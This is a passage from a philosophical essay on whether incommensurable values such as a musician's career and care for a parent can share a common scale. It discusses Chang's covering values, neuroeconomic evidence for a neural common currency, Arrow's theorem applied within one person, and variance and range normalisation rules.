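Chang also denies that there is a universal value, so her disagreement with Walasek and Brown is narrower than it first looks. They infer from the lack of a common currency between research and teaching that the selectors must decide on one of them alone. On Chang's account, a covering value need only rank the candidates. She describes a committee much like theirs, whose members consider philosophical talent, teaching, collegiality and fit with the curriculum. The members might agree that Cassandra is better than Dirk but disagree about how Dirk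 compares with Eliza. Chang thinks a nameless value may determine whether these judgements are correct, and elsewhere suggests that we can refer to such a value with a phrase like "being the right person for this job".

Her easy cases create a problem for the alternative. Suppose candidate 1 faces a rival with an h-index of 61 and a teaching rating of 9. Nearly any selector would prefer the rival, but selectors who decided on research alone would have to appoint candidate 1. If they decided on teaching alone, they would have to choose someone with an h-index of 2 and a teaching rating of 5 over candidate 1. The selectors could avoid both results by deciding on whichever value showed the more important difference, but then they would have to compare the two differences.

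The selectors could avoid this problem by choosing the candidate with the higher h-index unless the two are within five points of each other, and then choosing the one with the higher teaching rating. This rule gives the sensible answer in both cases and never trades research against teaching. It is one of a family of shortcuts, called lexicographic heuristics, that Walasek and Brown think could help people choose without a common currency. But suppose three candidates have h-indices of 62, 58 and 54 and teaching ratings of 4, 6 and 8. The second beats the first on teaching, and the third beats the second on teaching, but the first beats the third on research, so every candidate loses to another and the rule picks no winner.

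Walasek and Brown can accept this because, as psychologists, they expect people's choices to be inconsistent. They conclude that without a universal scale people must rely on ranks, which inevitably produces inconsistencies because of Arrow's theorem (explained in section 7). A circle like this one is a reason not to use the rule, but it isn't evidence against the claim that people use such rules.

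Walasek and Brown argue that several puzzling findings become less puzzling if we stop assuming that a universal scale exists. They don't claim to have shown that there is no such scale, acknowledging that it is hard to prove a negative. In preference reversals, for example, people choose one of two options in one setting and the other in a different setting, which is what we would expect if the setting changes the covering value. They limit their claim to everyday choices, such as those between flats that differ in rent and location, and leave out gambles.

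Reversals are good evidence against a fixed ranking that people apply everywhere, but not against every kind of common scale. A person could convert rent and location into one quantity and still reverse a preference, because they gave extra weight to whatever they had just been thinking about. People's choices within one setting would be more informative. If they regularly accept a small loss on one value for a large gain on another, but refuse when the gain is small, they are not deciding on one value at a time.

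If Walasek and Brown are right about the musician, thinking about music will lead to the conservatoire and thinking about care will lead to the parent's house. The choice might therefore change after a concert or a visit home. We would then understand why the musician kept wavering, but not which choice was better. Chang's theory is about what would make one choice better than the other.

### Morality and self-interest

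The phrase "a good life" is also ambiguous as a covering value. A life can be good for the person who lives it, or it can be morally admirable. The musician has reasons of both kinds. Studying abroad might be better for the musician, while caring for the parent is partly a duty to someone else.

According to Chang, the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick concluded that practical reason is hopelessly divided between the egoist's point of view and the utilitarian's, because no more comprehensive point of view can assess both. This division is often called the dualism of practical reason. Thomas Nagel likewise denies that we can resolve conflicts between personal and impersonal claims by bringing one under the other, or both under a third.

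David Copp, as Chang describes him, goes further. He rejects the idea of a more comprehensive standpoint, and assumes that without one it makes no sense to ask what we ought to do, taking both morality and self-interest into account. On this view, the musician may have a moral obligation to stay and a prudential reason to leave, but there is no further question of what the musician ought to do overall.

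Chang replies that this expects too much of a bridge. A standpoint that included both morality and self-interest would have to weigh every moral value against every prudential one, but a covering value only has to include the values in a particular conflict. A covering value could therefore bridge this parent's needs and this musician's career even if there is no comprehensive standpoint. That blocks the inference Chang attributes to Copp, but it doesn't show that the bridge exists.

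She relies on another easy case for that. A runner is leading a marathon in the last mile when she sees a stranger drowning in a pond. She will lose the race if she stops to save him, and he will die if she doesn't. Chang stipulates that the runner cares nothing for morality and that nobody will find out, so letting him drown would hardly affect her well-being. Self-interest favours running on, but she clearly has more reason to stop. Chang uses the invented word "prumorality" for whatever matters in such conflicts, and argues that here it refers to a value with moral and prudential parts.

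She compares two other pairs. Literary merit and sculptural merit are very different, but both contribute to artistic excellence, and a poor novel has less of it than a Henry Moore sculpture. Colour and mass have no such value in common, so a red stick isn't more of anything than a heavy stick is. Since we can easily make judgements about the runner, morality and self-interest seem more like the two kinds of artistic merit. She also says that Sidgwick never argued that a bridge was impossible and only confessed that he couldn't see one.

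The sceptic can explain differently why the case seems easy. When we say that the runner ought to stop, perhaps we mean only that she morally ought to, and the moral stakes are so high that we don't notice the qualification. We can test this with a case where self-interest seems to win. Suppose the musician has promised to go to the dentist with a friend, and the conservatoire then offers an audition at the same hour. Most people would think the musician should go to the audition, although the promise is a moral consideration.

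The sceptic can explain this verdict too. Chang notes that Samuel Scheffler and T. M. Scanlon think morality already allows for people's own projects and interests. If so, morality itself may permit the musician to break the promise, and we still haven't needed a standard that includes both morality and self-interest.

But a sceptic who explains the cases this way has to accept that the runner makes a moral mistake if she carries on and a prudential mistake if she stops, and that there is no further sense in which one mistake is worse than the other. If she asks whether she should care more about a life than a medal, the sceptic can only repeat that morally she should and prudentially she should not. I think few people who watched her run past would be satisfied with that answer.

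### Does a bridge need a further bridge?

Suppose one covering value includes music and care, and another includes morality and self-interest. If those two covering values conflict, we might seem to need a third that covers both, then a fourth, and so on until a single value covers everything. Chang rejects such a universal value.

She replies that the series need not continue, because different conflicts can have different covering values, as in the weak commensurability of section 3.

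Chang also doubts that every pair of values has a bridge. Even drinking a glass of milk very sloppily is not worse than turning the pages of a book with great elegance with respect to any value that includes both. If the values in a conflict have no bridge, nothing makes one option better overall, and Chang suspects that practical reason never requires us to make such a choice. The musician does have to choose between A and B, but can't infer from this alone that a bridge exists.

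A more serious regress starts when we ask which covering value to use. Chang separates the question of what matters in a situation from the question of what to do once we know what matters. She thinks we can get the first question wrong. For example, a runner who believes that only her own well-being is at stake has made a mistake before she weighs anything. But if we find out what matters by comparing possible covering values, Chang's principle implies that this comparison needs a covering value too. She deliberately leaves open how we settle what matters.

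Sometimes we don't need to compare the values. If a dean tells a philosophy department to appoint someone in ethics, the department doesn't have to work out whether ethics matters more than logic. Walasek and Brown avoid the regress differently, because a goal or a mood can cause someone to use a particular covering value without justifying that use.

The musician has no dean to set the covering value. A relative may call the choice a family matter, and a teacher may call it a career decision. The musician can reject both descriptions without ranking them, because each leaves out something that matters, as the runner's did. But there may be several ways to include both music and care. One is to hold that a rare talent creates a strong claim to develop it, and another is to put the needs of people close to us first unless that requires an extreme sacrifice. These could rank A and B differently.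 To choose between them, the musician must either appeal to another covering value or stop without further justification.

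## Is there a common currency in the brain?

A musician's brain may work out how many points of care a point of music is worth, even if the musician can't say. Many neuroscientists think that before a choice, the brain converts different rewards, such as food, money and company, into a single kind of signal, and that the person then chooses the option with the strongest signal. This is the neural common currency hypothesis. Minsky could only speculate about such a currency, but researchers have since looked for one with electrodes and brain scanners.

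Whether the brain has a common currency depends on what counts as one. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) defines value as a single number for the worth of an item. Each option must have this number by itself, not only relative to other options, and the numbers must be comparable across types of goods. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) requires slightly less, a continuous scale that represents either the sizes of values or the sizes of the differences between them. On both definitions, a brain that only ranks its options doesn't have a common currency.

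### Why an animal might need one

An animal has only one body, so it can't graze and run from a predator at the same time. The best response depends on how hungry the animal is and how near the predator is. An animal living among predators would starve if it always ran and get eaten if it always grazed, so something has to weigh food against safety.

Sripada calls one version of this reasoning the "How else?" argument. A common scale is an efficient way to store many trade-offs. An animal that dealt with 20 kinds of good would need 190 exchange rates if it stored one for each pair, but only 20 numbers if it put every good on the same scale. If one food stopped being nourishing, the animal could revise one number instead of 19 rates.

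This shows that a currency would be useful, but it doesn't show that animals have one. Walasek and Brown reply that natural selection favours leaving related offspring, which simple rules can achieve without calculating value. Selection could have given us a preference for symmetrical faces and another for high-calorie drinks without any way to trade one for the other. Their reply is more convincing for faces and drinks than for feeding and fleeing, which compete many times a day. Even there, an animal could follow a rule such as "run when the predator is within 50 metres, or within 20 if very hungry". That rule trades food against safety but provides no way to compare either with anything else.

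### Monkeys choosing between juices

The best-known evidence comes from *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006), in which monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey chooses equally often between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. If value rises in proportion to the amount, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple, and we can measure every offer in drops of apple. Two drops of grape are worth six of apple, so the monkey should choose them over five drops of apple but not over seven. The researchers can infer this exchange rate from the monkey's choices, then look for neurons whose activity tracks value on that scale.

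Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, and the activity of 505 of them varied with what was on offer. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three types of cell from this experiment:

- Offer value cells followed the value of one of the two juices.
- Chosen value cells followed the value of whichever juice the monkey chose.
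- Taste cells showed which juice the monkey chose, whatever the amount.

The activity of these cells didn't depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared on or which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it. They were therefore responding to the juices and not to a planned movement.

Chosen value cells are the best evidence for a common unit, because the same cell responds to both juices on one scale. But these cells represent the result of the choice. Offer value cells, which are thought to provide the input to that choice, each respond to the value of only one juice. It is therefore less clear how the monkey's brain compared the two juices to make the choice.

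Other experiments used less similar rewards. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes choices between bundles of two rewards. Single neurons responded similarly to bundles that the animals liked equally, even though the amounts differed. In an experiment by Watson and Platt, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the activity of orbitofrontal neurons varied with the value implied by that trade-off. Juice and pictures are much less alike than two juices, so this result is better evidence of a currency that covers different kinds of reward.

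Evidence also suggests that these signals affect choices. Animals that have eaten their fill of one food normally switch to another, but Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that they do so much less after damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex. They also describe a study by Camille and colleagues in which patients with orbitofrontal damage chose between combinations of foods and were more likely than matched controls to have circular preferences. More recently, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reported that weak electrical stimulation of this region in monkeys disrupted the comparison of values without altering the values of the offers.

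### People choosing between money, food and faces

Most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI, which detects changes in blood flow and oxygen that accompany brain activity. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list experiments in which people traded money against food, consumer goods or waiting time. In another, people made hypothetical choices between saving more lives and having a better chance of a successful rescue. All of these studies found activity related to value in the central or medial orbitofrontal cortex.

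Activity in the same place is weak evidence of a common code, because a small region contains many neurons, and some might respond to money while others nearby respond to food. Walasek and Brown describe a more direct test, in which people traded money for views of attractive faces. Activity towards the back of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, tracked the exchange rate between the two rewards. They report a similar finding for food and money. These findings are closer to what the hypothesis predicts, because we wouldn't expect two unrelated signals in the same region to reflect how much of one reward a person will give up for the other.

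Researchers can also train a computer program to predict value from patterns of brain activity for one kind of reward, then test it on another. According to *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, two studies predicted value or preferences across categories this way. But they used only rewards, so the programs might have been detecting saliency, which is how significant something is, rather than how good it is. A large prize and a painful shock are both highly salient, but only the prize is good. An experiment with both rewards and punishments can separate the two explanations.

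Some tests found a shared code alongside more specialised ones. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) asked people to choose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard described. Activity in the front part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked value in both cases, and a program trained on brain activity from the visual trials could read value in the spoken ones. Visual and auditory areas also responded to value, but their codes were more specialised. The experiment varied how people learned about an option, not what was good about it, so it doesn't show that the shared code extends to different kinds of value.

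For the musician, a more relevant question is whether the brain uses the same code for what is good for oneself and what is good for someone else. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* tested this with two tasks. Activity in both the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex above it correlated with value for self and for others, but only the dorsomedial region had a detectable code that carried over from one person to the other. So a region can respond to both kinds of value without using a shared code, and the shared code may lie outside the ventromedial region, the one best known for value.

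The results from rats and mice are different again. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that separate groups of cells in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex encode the amount of food and the delay before it arrives. They suggest the rodent region may not correspond closely to the primate one, or that the experiments differed too much to compare. Rodents still have to decide whether a larger meal is worth waiting for. If no other part of the rodent brain combines the two codes, an animal can make this trade-off without a common signal.

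### What else the signals could be

Hayden and Niv accept that the activity of many neurons correlates with value, but think other explanations fit the evidence. In an early experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This response reflects which option the animal prefers, not how much the reward is worth. It also looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one.

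Defenders of the hypothesis cite a later study in which Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that neurons encoding the value of one juice responded the same way whichever juice was the alternative, a property they call menu invariance. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares this to valuing steak the same whether the menu also offers salmon or lobster. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think Tremblay and Schultz saw neurons adjusting their responses to the range of values on offer. Hayden and Niv reply that most studies have found responses that depend on the alternatives, and that a code for relative preference is the simpler explanation.

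They also suspect that some supposed value signals only identify the reward. Rich and Wallis trained a program to tell from a monkey's orbitofrontal activity whether it had been offered 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice. The program did better than chance, but it could have done so if each amount had its own pattern of activity that identified it without representing its value, as a shirt number identifies a player without measuring how good they are.

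Hayden and Niv propose a way to test whether the neurons encode value. Researchers could show a monkey two offers of 0.05 millilitres together, a combination it had never seen before. If the neurons encode value, they should respond as they do to a single offer of 0.10 millilitres. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had done this. The experiment would be a good test of whether the neurons have a scale for one juice, but testing for a common currency also requires an experiment with two juices. If a monkey values one drop of grape juice as much as three drops of apple, a new combination of one drop of each should produce the same response as four drops of apple, unless the monkey particularly likes or dislikes having both.

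Even that would not solve what Hayden and Niv call the neuroeconomic relativity problem. Researchers infer value from choices, so anything else that influences choices, such as attention, will also be correlated with value. To show that a neuron encodes value and not preference, they would need cases where the two differ, but they can measure value only through preference.

Walasek and Brown raise a similar worry about rules of thumb when they interpret the brain data. Under one such rule, people choose the option that is best on whichever attribute varies most between the options. This rule often picks the same option as a calculation of overall utility would, so brain activity can be correlated with utility even in someone who never calculated it. Defenders of the common currency reply that the rule can't handle goods of different kinds, because it has to compare how much the attributes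 vary. In the juice experiment, for example, the amounts differ by a number of drops, but the difference in flavour between grape and apple can't be measured in drops. Walasek and Brown think this reply only reveals a difficulty for the neuroeconomists, who also have to explain how anyone compares goods of different kinds.

The reply makes the rule an unlikely explanation of the juice experiments, but Walasek and Brown also make a broader point that doesn't depend on the rule. A neural signal might show how well an option serves whichever covering value matters at the moment, without requiring a higher scale that includes every covering value. Two juices both satisfy thirst and taste good, so a monkey could compare them on a scale that was useless for anything else. The experiments with pictures and faces are harder to explain this way, though they still involve rewards that the chooser enjoys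 immediately.

### Choosing without calculating values

The brain might also learn what to do without storing the value of each option. Hayden and Niv take this idea from reinforcement learning, a family of mathematical methods for learning from rewards. Some of these methods estimate the value of each action, but others directly adjust how likely the learner is to perform it, making it more likely when it turns out better than expected and less likely when it turns out worse.

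Suppose four actions produce one, two, three and three drops of juice. A learner of the second kind may end up always choosing the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights are useful for getting juice, but they don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first, so nobody could recover an exchange rate from them.

Some human behaviour fits this account. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. They then chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one. The rewarding option was clearly worth more, since it sometimes brought a reward and never a punishment, but people tended to choose the punishing one. This makes sense if they had learned to favour one option in each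 pair and avoid the other, but not if they had learned what each option was worth.

Sripada replies that these methods still need a common currency during learning. If an action sometimes brings food and sometimes safety, the learner must add the two to know whether the action did better than expected. He is right, and Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning presupposes a common unit for rewards in this sense. So if brains learn to trade food against safety in this way, they must have a common currency at some stage, although it may no longer be available when they choose.

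His reply depends on brains learning this way, which Sripada admits is still disputed. It also doesn't help much with unfamiliar decisions. A monkey can choose between juices hundreds of times, but the musician has never studied abroad or moved in with an ailing parent, so he has no record of rewards from either.

Sripada argues that a currency can also settle disagreements between different systems in the brain. Suppose one system estimates that option A is worth 12 units and B 4, while another recommends B without giving either a value. The brain can't compare 12 units with a recommendation, but it can compare how reliable, fast and demanding each system has been. Sripada cites experiments in which people switched between ways of deciding as this account predicts, though he doesn't regard the evidence as decisive. He gives a similar account of rules of thumb. He concedes that people who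 follow such a rule don't choose directly by value, but thinks they learn which rules to use from how well those rules have worked.

This is a reasonable account of how people might decide which system or rule to trust, but it assumes there is already a way to score each one's past results. If one part of the musician's mind had usually favoured music and another had favoured care, we couldn't say which had the better record without knowing how much music and care are worth.

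### How stable the rates are

A brain could convert every reward into one signal but use a different rate each time. Some changes in the rate are sensible. After drinking a lot of apple juice, a monkey should accept less grape juice in exchange for the same amount of apple juice. A change in the rate is more troubling if nothing relevant to the rewards has changed.

Neurons adjust to the range on offer, which could have had this effect. Suppose a neuron fires 20 more times per second for the largest offer of apple juice than for none. If the largest offer is four drops, each drop adds five spikes per second. If it is eight drops, each adds only 2.5. A brain that compared raw firing rates would then give apple half its former weight, so a drop of grape would be worth six drops of apple instead of three. Adding the musician's raw scores after changing the scale for music would be the same mistake.

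*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that monkeys' preferences stayed the same when the range of values on offer changed, and concludes that the brain corrects for neurons' adjustment to the range before choosing. This is good evidence that the exchange rate between two juices can stay stable. The adjustment also means that a neuron's firing rate is not itself the currency, because the same firing rate represents different values on different occasions.

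But the way an offer is presented can affect the rate. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, monkeys chose between juices offered either together or one after the other. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys chose less consistently and were biased towards the second offer and towards the juice they generally preferred. If a monkey preferred grape, it would therefore have taken more apple to make it indifferent than when the juices were offered together, even though both juices tasted the same as before.

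People's rates seem even less stable when they put a price on pain. Walasek and Brown cite research in which how much people paid for pain relief depended strongly on how much money they had available. Suppose someone with €2 to spend pays €1 to avoid a small electric shock. If money and pain have a stable exchange rate, they should still pay about €1 when they have €4. If they pay €2 instead, they are spending half of what they have each time, and their price for avoiding the same shock has doubled.

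Diminishing marginal utility is unlikely to explain this, because an extra €2 makes almost no difference to what most people can afford. People probably judge a price by comparing it with the money in front of them. This is evidence against a stable price for pain, but weaker evidence against a stable signal in the brain, because a person might find the shock equally bad both times and not know how to express that in euros. Walasek and Brown themselves think money is a poor measure, because it can buy so many things that people may have different ones in mind.

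Sripada also answers their argument from preference reversals, described in section 5. He thinks reversals are a problem for the utility functions economists use to summarise consistent choices, but not for a mechanism in the brain. In a model he describes, attention moves at random between the attributes of the options, and each option's advantages add up on a single scale until one option's total reaches a threshold. Suppose two job candidates are about equally popular, one for personality and the other for work ethic. If a third candidate resembles the first, those two split the support that comes when attention falls on personality, so the first candidate loses about half their support and the second loses hardly any. But a scale that depends on attention like this could leave the musician wavering between A and B, just as Walasek and Brown's theory does.

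### Whether the rates are the right ones

Even a stable exchange rate might be a bad one, and the experiments were not designed to test for that. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad say that the choices they study have no intrinsically correct answer. A monkey that will give up three drops of apple juice for one of grape isn't mistaken, so the researchers can treat whatever it chooses as the measure of value. But the musician might be mistaken about how much the parent's care matters, and researchers who measured that value by the musician's choices could not detect the mistake.

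Reinforcement learning doesn't supply the right rate either. In Sripada's account, a learner starts with a set of basic aims, such as nourishment and safety, and a weight for each. Experience then teaches it which actions achieve those aims. A learner that gives safety too little weight will become very good at getting food in dangerous places, and nothing in the learning process will correct the weight. Natural selection may have set some of our weights, but it would have favoured those that helped our ancestors leave descendants, and the musician isn't trying to decide which option would leave more descendants.

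Preferences can also change for bad reasons, and the brain's signals change with them. Hayden and Niv point out that directing someone's attention to an item can make them more likely to choose it. Methods like this also change activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, although they shouldn't make the item more valuable. Suppose a scanner showed that the musician's response to the conservatoire had grown stronger over the past month. The musician might have discovered that the parent needs less help than expected, which is a good reason to go, or might only have spent the month looking at photographs of the concert hall. The scan could look the same in both cases, so the musician would have to ask what caused the change before treating it as a reason to go.

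## Rankings and rescaling: building a common scale by rule

If neither reflection nor a brain scan gives the musician a justified exchange rate, a rule might supply one. The rule would combine the separate scores for music and care into an overall ranking, without anyone first deciding how much each value matters. Elections similarly combine the rankings of many voters who share no unit of satisfaction, and voting theory shows that a rule can do little with rankings alone.

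### Arrow's theorem with values as voters

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a few conditions that look modest. Walasek and Brown apply his theorem to a single person by putting values in place of voters. In the musician's case, a rule would turn a ranking for music and a ranking for care into an overall ranking that is complete and transitive. Arrow's conditions are then:

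- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an overall ranking whatever the rankings for music and care are.
- Pareto: if every value favours one option over another, the overall ranking puts that option higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two options depends only on how each value ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single value gets its way on every pair of options that it doesn't rank equal.

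Walasek and Brown describe the last condition as giving every vote the same weight, but it is much weaker. If a person had five values, a majority rule could give one of them two votes and the others one each without making any of them a dictator.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options. To see why with two values, suppose that neither ranks any two options equal, and that A, the conservatoire, ranks above B, the parent's house, on music but below it on care. The rule must rank A above B, rank B above A or declare a tie.

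If the rule puts A above B, independence requires it to do so whenever music favours A and care favours B, wherever they rank C. Suppose music ranks the options A, B, C, and care ranks B above both A and C. The rule puts A above B, and it puts B above C because both values agree, so transitivity puts A above C. This follows however care ranks A against C, so music's ranking alone decides that pair. The same kind of argument extends this to every other pair, so music is a dictator. If the rule had put B above A, care would have been the dictator.

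Allowing ties doesn't help. Suppose A and B tie overall, and the options rank A, B, C by music and B, C, A by care. B is above C on both values, so B must be above C overall, and so must A, since it ties with B. Music has then overruled care on A and C. But we have just seen that a value that overrules the other on one pair does so on every pair, so music must also overrule care on A and B, which means they can't tie.

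Arrow's theorem allows the other value to break the dictator's ties. If music dictates, the musician can rank the options A, C, B, E, D. If care dictates, the order is B, C, E, A, D. Both policies are consistent, so Walasek and Brown's claim that relying on ranks inevitably leads to inconsistency is a little too strong. But if music always dictated, the musician would finish practising scales before helping a parent who had fallen, and if care always did, the musician would give up a career to save the parent the slightest inconvenience.

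### Why finer scores don't escape the theorem

Ratings on an interval scale give more information than a ranking. For example, they can show that C lies halfway between the best and worst options for music. Arrow's result still holds if we keep independence and treat the zero and unit of each scale as arbitrary. This extension is usually credited to the economist Amartya Sen.

To see why, consider A and B alone. Their music scores are 10 and 0, but changing the zero and unit can turn these into 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 7, or any other two numbers with A's higher. We can do the same to their care scores, as long as B's stays higher. If the rule may use only the scores of A and B, and rescaling must not affect its answer, the answer can depend only on which option scores higher on each value. The rule is then limited to order again, so one value must dictate.

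The fact that C lies halfway involves three options, so independence prevents us from using it to rank A against B. Walasek and Brown conclude that people gain nothing from coding incommensurable values more finely than by rank. This follows if the rule must respect independence, but a rule that depends on the other options can use the finer information, as the rescaling rules described below do.

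### Circular preferences

When there are three or more values, one natural rule is to prefer whichever option wins on more of them. Walasek and Brown give an example with three flats:

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Rent | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Size | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Flat 1 beats flat 2 on location and size, flat 2 beats flat 3 on location and rent, and flat 3 beats flat 1 on rent and size. Someone who followed the rule would prefer flat 1 to flat 2, flat 2 to flat 3, and flat 3 to flat 1, and no utility function can represent those preferences.

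Some evidence suggests that people choose this way. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory can't even approximately describe many people's preferences in economic situations, because the theory requires transitivity. In his experiment, participants compared possible marriage partners two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and each fell short on one of the three. According to *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018), a significant portion of the participants had the same circular preferences.

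Someone who had no preference and guessed in each of the three comparisons would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. But guessing would produce circles in both directions equally often. The participants' circles ran in the same direction, which suggests that they were responding to the partners' qualities in a similar way, perhaps by counting how many favoured each partner. The experiment does not show whether this is a good way to choose a partner.

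Counting can also reverse a preference when an option disappears. In another of Walasek and Brown's examples, three flats are compared on seven attributes. Flat 1 is best on three attributes, while the others are best on two each. It also has the best average rank, so it seems the natural choice. But if flat 2 becomes unavailable, flat 3 beats flat 1 on four of the seven attributes, even though neither of those flats has changed.

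### Must one person's values meet Arrow's conditions?

Arrow designed his conditions for societies, and one might object that a single person does not need them. A voting system has to work for whatever rankings the voters turn out to have, but the musician has only one ranking for music and one for care. On this view, the musician has no reason to want a rule that could handle every other combination.

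Suppose the musician has only rankings to go on and treats all conflicts alike, so that whenever music favours one option and care another, the outcome is the same. The musician's actual rankings are enough to rule out a tie. Music favours A over C and E, while care favours both over A, so A would tie with both. But C dominates E, and A can't be equal to two options when one is better than the other. The musician must therefore always side with music or always side with care.

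A defender of the objection can reply that the musician shouldn't treat all these conflicts alike, because some of the differences are much larger than others. This is right, but it requires comparing differences in music with differences in care, which the musician was trying to avoid.

Non-dictatorship also has a different justification within one person. The reason to avoid a dictatorial value is that it gives bad answers, such as finishing the scales, rather than that it is unfair to the other values, which can't have grievances as voters can.

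Walasek and Brown mention another way out, which is to restrict which combinations of rankings are allowed. We can sometimes arrange the options in a line so that each value's ranking rises to a peak and then falls. The musician's three undominated options fit this pattern in the order A, C, B, with music's peak at A and care's at B. Majority rule then produces no circles as long as the number of values is odd. If the musician also valued seeing old friends, and C was best for that, C would beat A and B by two values to one each. But with only music and care, the values disagree about every pair, so majority rule can't choose among the three options.

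That leaves independence, which in an election stops minor candidates from affecting which of the others wins. A person might be willing to give it up, since the other options can show whether a difference of ten points is large or small.

### Equal range and equal variance

Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty have developed rules of this kind. Many think that someone unsure which moral theory is true should maximise expected choice-worthiness. To calculate this for an option, they multiply the strength of each theory's reasons for choosing it by the person's credence in that theory, then add the results. Like the musician, they need a common scale to do this.

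In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord study rules that create a common scale by normalisation, which means rescaling each theory's scores so that some statistical property is the same for all of them. They add, more speculatively, that these rules might also combine incommensurable goods. For example, a government could use one to decide whether to adopt a development programme that would improve people's well-being but harm the environment.

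The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed that competing theories should all have the same maximum and the same minimum in any situation. If *v*(*x*) is the score that option *x* gets on one value, his rule replaces it with

(*v*(*x*) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score),

so that each value runs from zero to one, as in the weighted sum of section 4.

MacAskill and his co-authors prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how spread out the scores are. If there are *n* options and *m* is their average score, the variance is

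σ² = [the sum of (*v*(*x*) − *m*)² over all options] / *n*.

The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance. Dividing each value's scores by their own σ gives them a variance of one. The music scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, while the care scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 35.2.

| Option | Total with equal range | Total with equal variance |
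|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 2.78 |
| B | 1.00 | 2.84 |
| C | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.40 | 1.14 |

So the musician should go to the conservatoire under Lockhart's rule and go home under the variance rule. Both rules set a constant exchange rate between music and care. Lockhart's rule, which equalizes ranges, makes a point of music worth ten points of care, and the variance rule makes it worth about 8.8. A and B tie when a point of music is worth nine points of care, so the two rules rank them differently.

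We could equalise other properties instead. Sen, arguing against equal range, pointed out that giving the worst option 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1 would be just as symmetrical. With a fixed number of options, this equalises the gap between the worst score and the average. Andrew Sepielli asked why we should equalise the maximum and minimum rather than the maximum and mean. MacAskill and colleagues consider two more rules of their own.

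| What the rule makes equal | Points of care per point of music | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst | 10.0 | A |
| Variance | 8.8 | B |
| Gap between average and worst | 13.3 | A |
| Gap between best and average | 8.6 | B |
| Average distance from the median | 9.3 | A |
| Average difference between two options | 9.6 | A |

All six rates fall within the range of six to 14 that the musician was sure of in section 3. The musician's judgements therefore can't eliminate any of the rules, and we need some other reason to prefer one.

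### What equal say might mean

MacAskill and colleagues appeal to what they call the principle of equal say. If a person has equal credence in two theories, the theories should in some sense have equal influence over what that person does. They first use examples to show that some rules violate this principle.

Two of the rules give unequal influence to theories that are mirror images of each other. Suppose one theory rates most options about equally good and a few terrible, while another rates most about equally bad and a few wonderful. It seems they should have the same influence, since each is the other turned upside down. But equalising the gap between the best option and the average gives the first theory more influence, and equalising the gap between the average and the worst gives the second more.

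Equal range passes this test but ignores everything between the extremes. In one example, Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. Equal range makes a lie as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

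Equal variance reduces the influence of a theory that sorts options into two groups. Suppose one such theory scores four options 0, 0, 1 and 1, and another theory scores them 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their ranges are equal, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.35. After we divide each theory's scores by its standard deviation, the gap between best and worst is 2 for the first and about 2.8 for the second.

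The paper also gives two formal arguments for the variance rule. The first treats a theory's scores as the coordinates of a point. In the musician's case, the five music scores give a point in five dimensions. A value that gave every option the same score would have no effect on the choice, so we can measure a value's influence by its distance from the nearest point at which all five scores are equal. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences from the average, which is 80 for music and 6,200 for care. The distances are therefore about 8.9 and 78.7. To make them equal, we multiply the music scores by 78.7/8.9, or about 8.8, which is the variance rule's rate.

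This argument uses straight-line distance. If we measured distance by the largest difference on any single option, the same argument would support equal range. If we added up the differences, it would support equalising the average distance from the median. MacAskill and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they admit that the choice is partly mathematical taste. It would be strange for the musician's decision to emigrate to depend on mathematical taste.

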